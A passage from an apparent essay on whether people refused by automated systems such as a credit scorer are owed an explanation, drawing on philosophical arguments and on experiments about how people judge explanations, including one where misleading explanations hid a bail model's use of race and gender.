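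But comparisons between groups can miss a mistake that affects only a few people. Suppose SmartCredit treats everyone fairly except those who, like Lucie, have just moved home from abroad and have two bank accounts in different currencies. Her data are correct and no statistic about the city looks odd. Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to justify a right to one.

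An explanation may only rarely help someone who has been refused, but nobody can tell in advance which refusals those are. Legal systems keep appeals even though most of them fail. But an appeal is useful because a judge can find errors, and a right to explanation would do little if institutions could satisfy it with a plausible letter. So the dispute depends partly on how often decisions go wrong in ways that only an explanation would reveal, which is hard to measure without the explanations. It also depends on whether people should have a right that they rarely benefit from.

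In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) argues that the moral motives for wanting an explanation call for something that is difficult, and perhaps impossible, to extract from an automated system. In a passage that the blogger Downes quotes, she observes that when we ask for the reasons behind a decision, we treat its source as a rational being like ourselves. If SmartCredit isn't one, Lucie's question is misplaced when she puts it to SmartCredit. But she can ask the bank, whose managers are rational beings and chose to let SmartCredit decide.

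The bank may also owe Lucie something before she asks anything. In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue that decision-makers have duties of consideration towards the people they decide about, and that using automated systems sometimes violates these duties. The duties concern both what decision-makers know and what they do. This would explain what is troubling about a bank that sincerely believes its letter about the debt. The bank has refused Lucie a home without knowing why, and that would be a failing even if she never read the letter.

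### How people judge the explanations they get

People sometimes accept empty reasons, which is a reason not to judge a justification by how many people accept it. In 1978, Ellen Langer and colleagues had experimenters ask 120 people at a library copying machine to let them go first. When an experimenter had five pages to copy, 60 per cent agreed if she gave no reason, 94 per cent if she said she was in a rush, and 93 per cent if she said "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing. When she had twenty pages, 24 per cent agreed whether she gave the empty reason or none, and 42 per cent agreed if she said she was in a rush. People evidently pay more attention to a reason when more is at stake, so a mortgage applicant may be less likely to accept an empty one.

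In experiments published in 2018, Binns and colleagues tested four styles of explanation for automated decisions, including loan refusals. The explanations described how strongly each factor had counted, which changes would have altered the result, a similar past case, or statistics about people in the same categories. Among 325 people who each saw only one style, the style made no clear difference to how just they thought the decision was. But 65 people who saw several styles rated decisions as less just when the explanation was a similar past case. People may judge explanations more critically when they can compare them, but a bank normally sends an applicant only one explanation.

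Mireia Yurrita and colleagues (2023) showed 267 people invented loan decisions and varied whether they came with an explanation, human oversight and a chance to contest them. People given an explanation felt better informed by the lender, and people given a chance to contest the decision thought better of the procedure. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight improved either. This is some support for treating an explanation and a chance to contest as separate things that a lender should provide. But the participants had no real loan at stake. Also, neither this experiment nor those of Binns's team compared a list of factors with an argument that the lender's rule was fair.

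Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani (2020) deliberately misled a few dozen people with a background in law or criminal justice about a model for bail decisions. They built the model to rely on race and gender, which the participants considered unacceptable. Some of the explanations they wrote matched the model's decisions closely but left out race and gender and cited correlated facts that sounded legitimate. People who read these were much more willing to trust the model than people who read that the same model used race and gender. Readers could not have learned from the misleading explanations what the model relied on.
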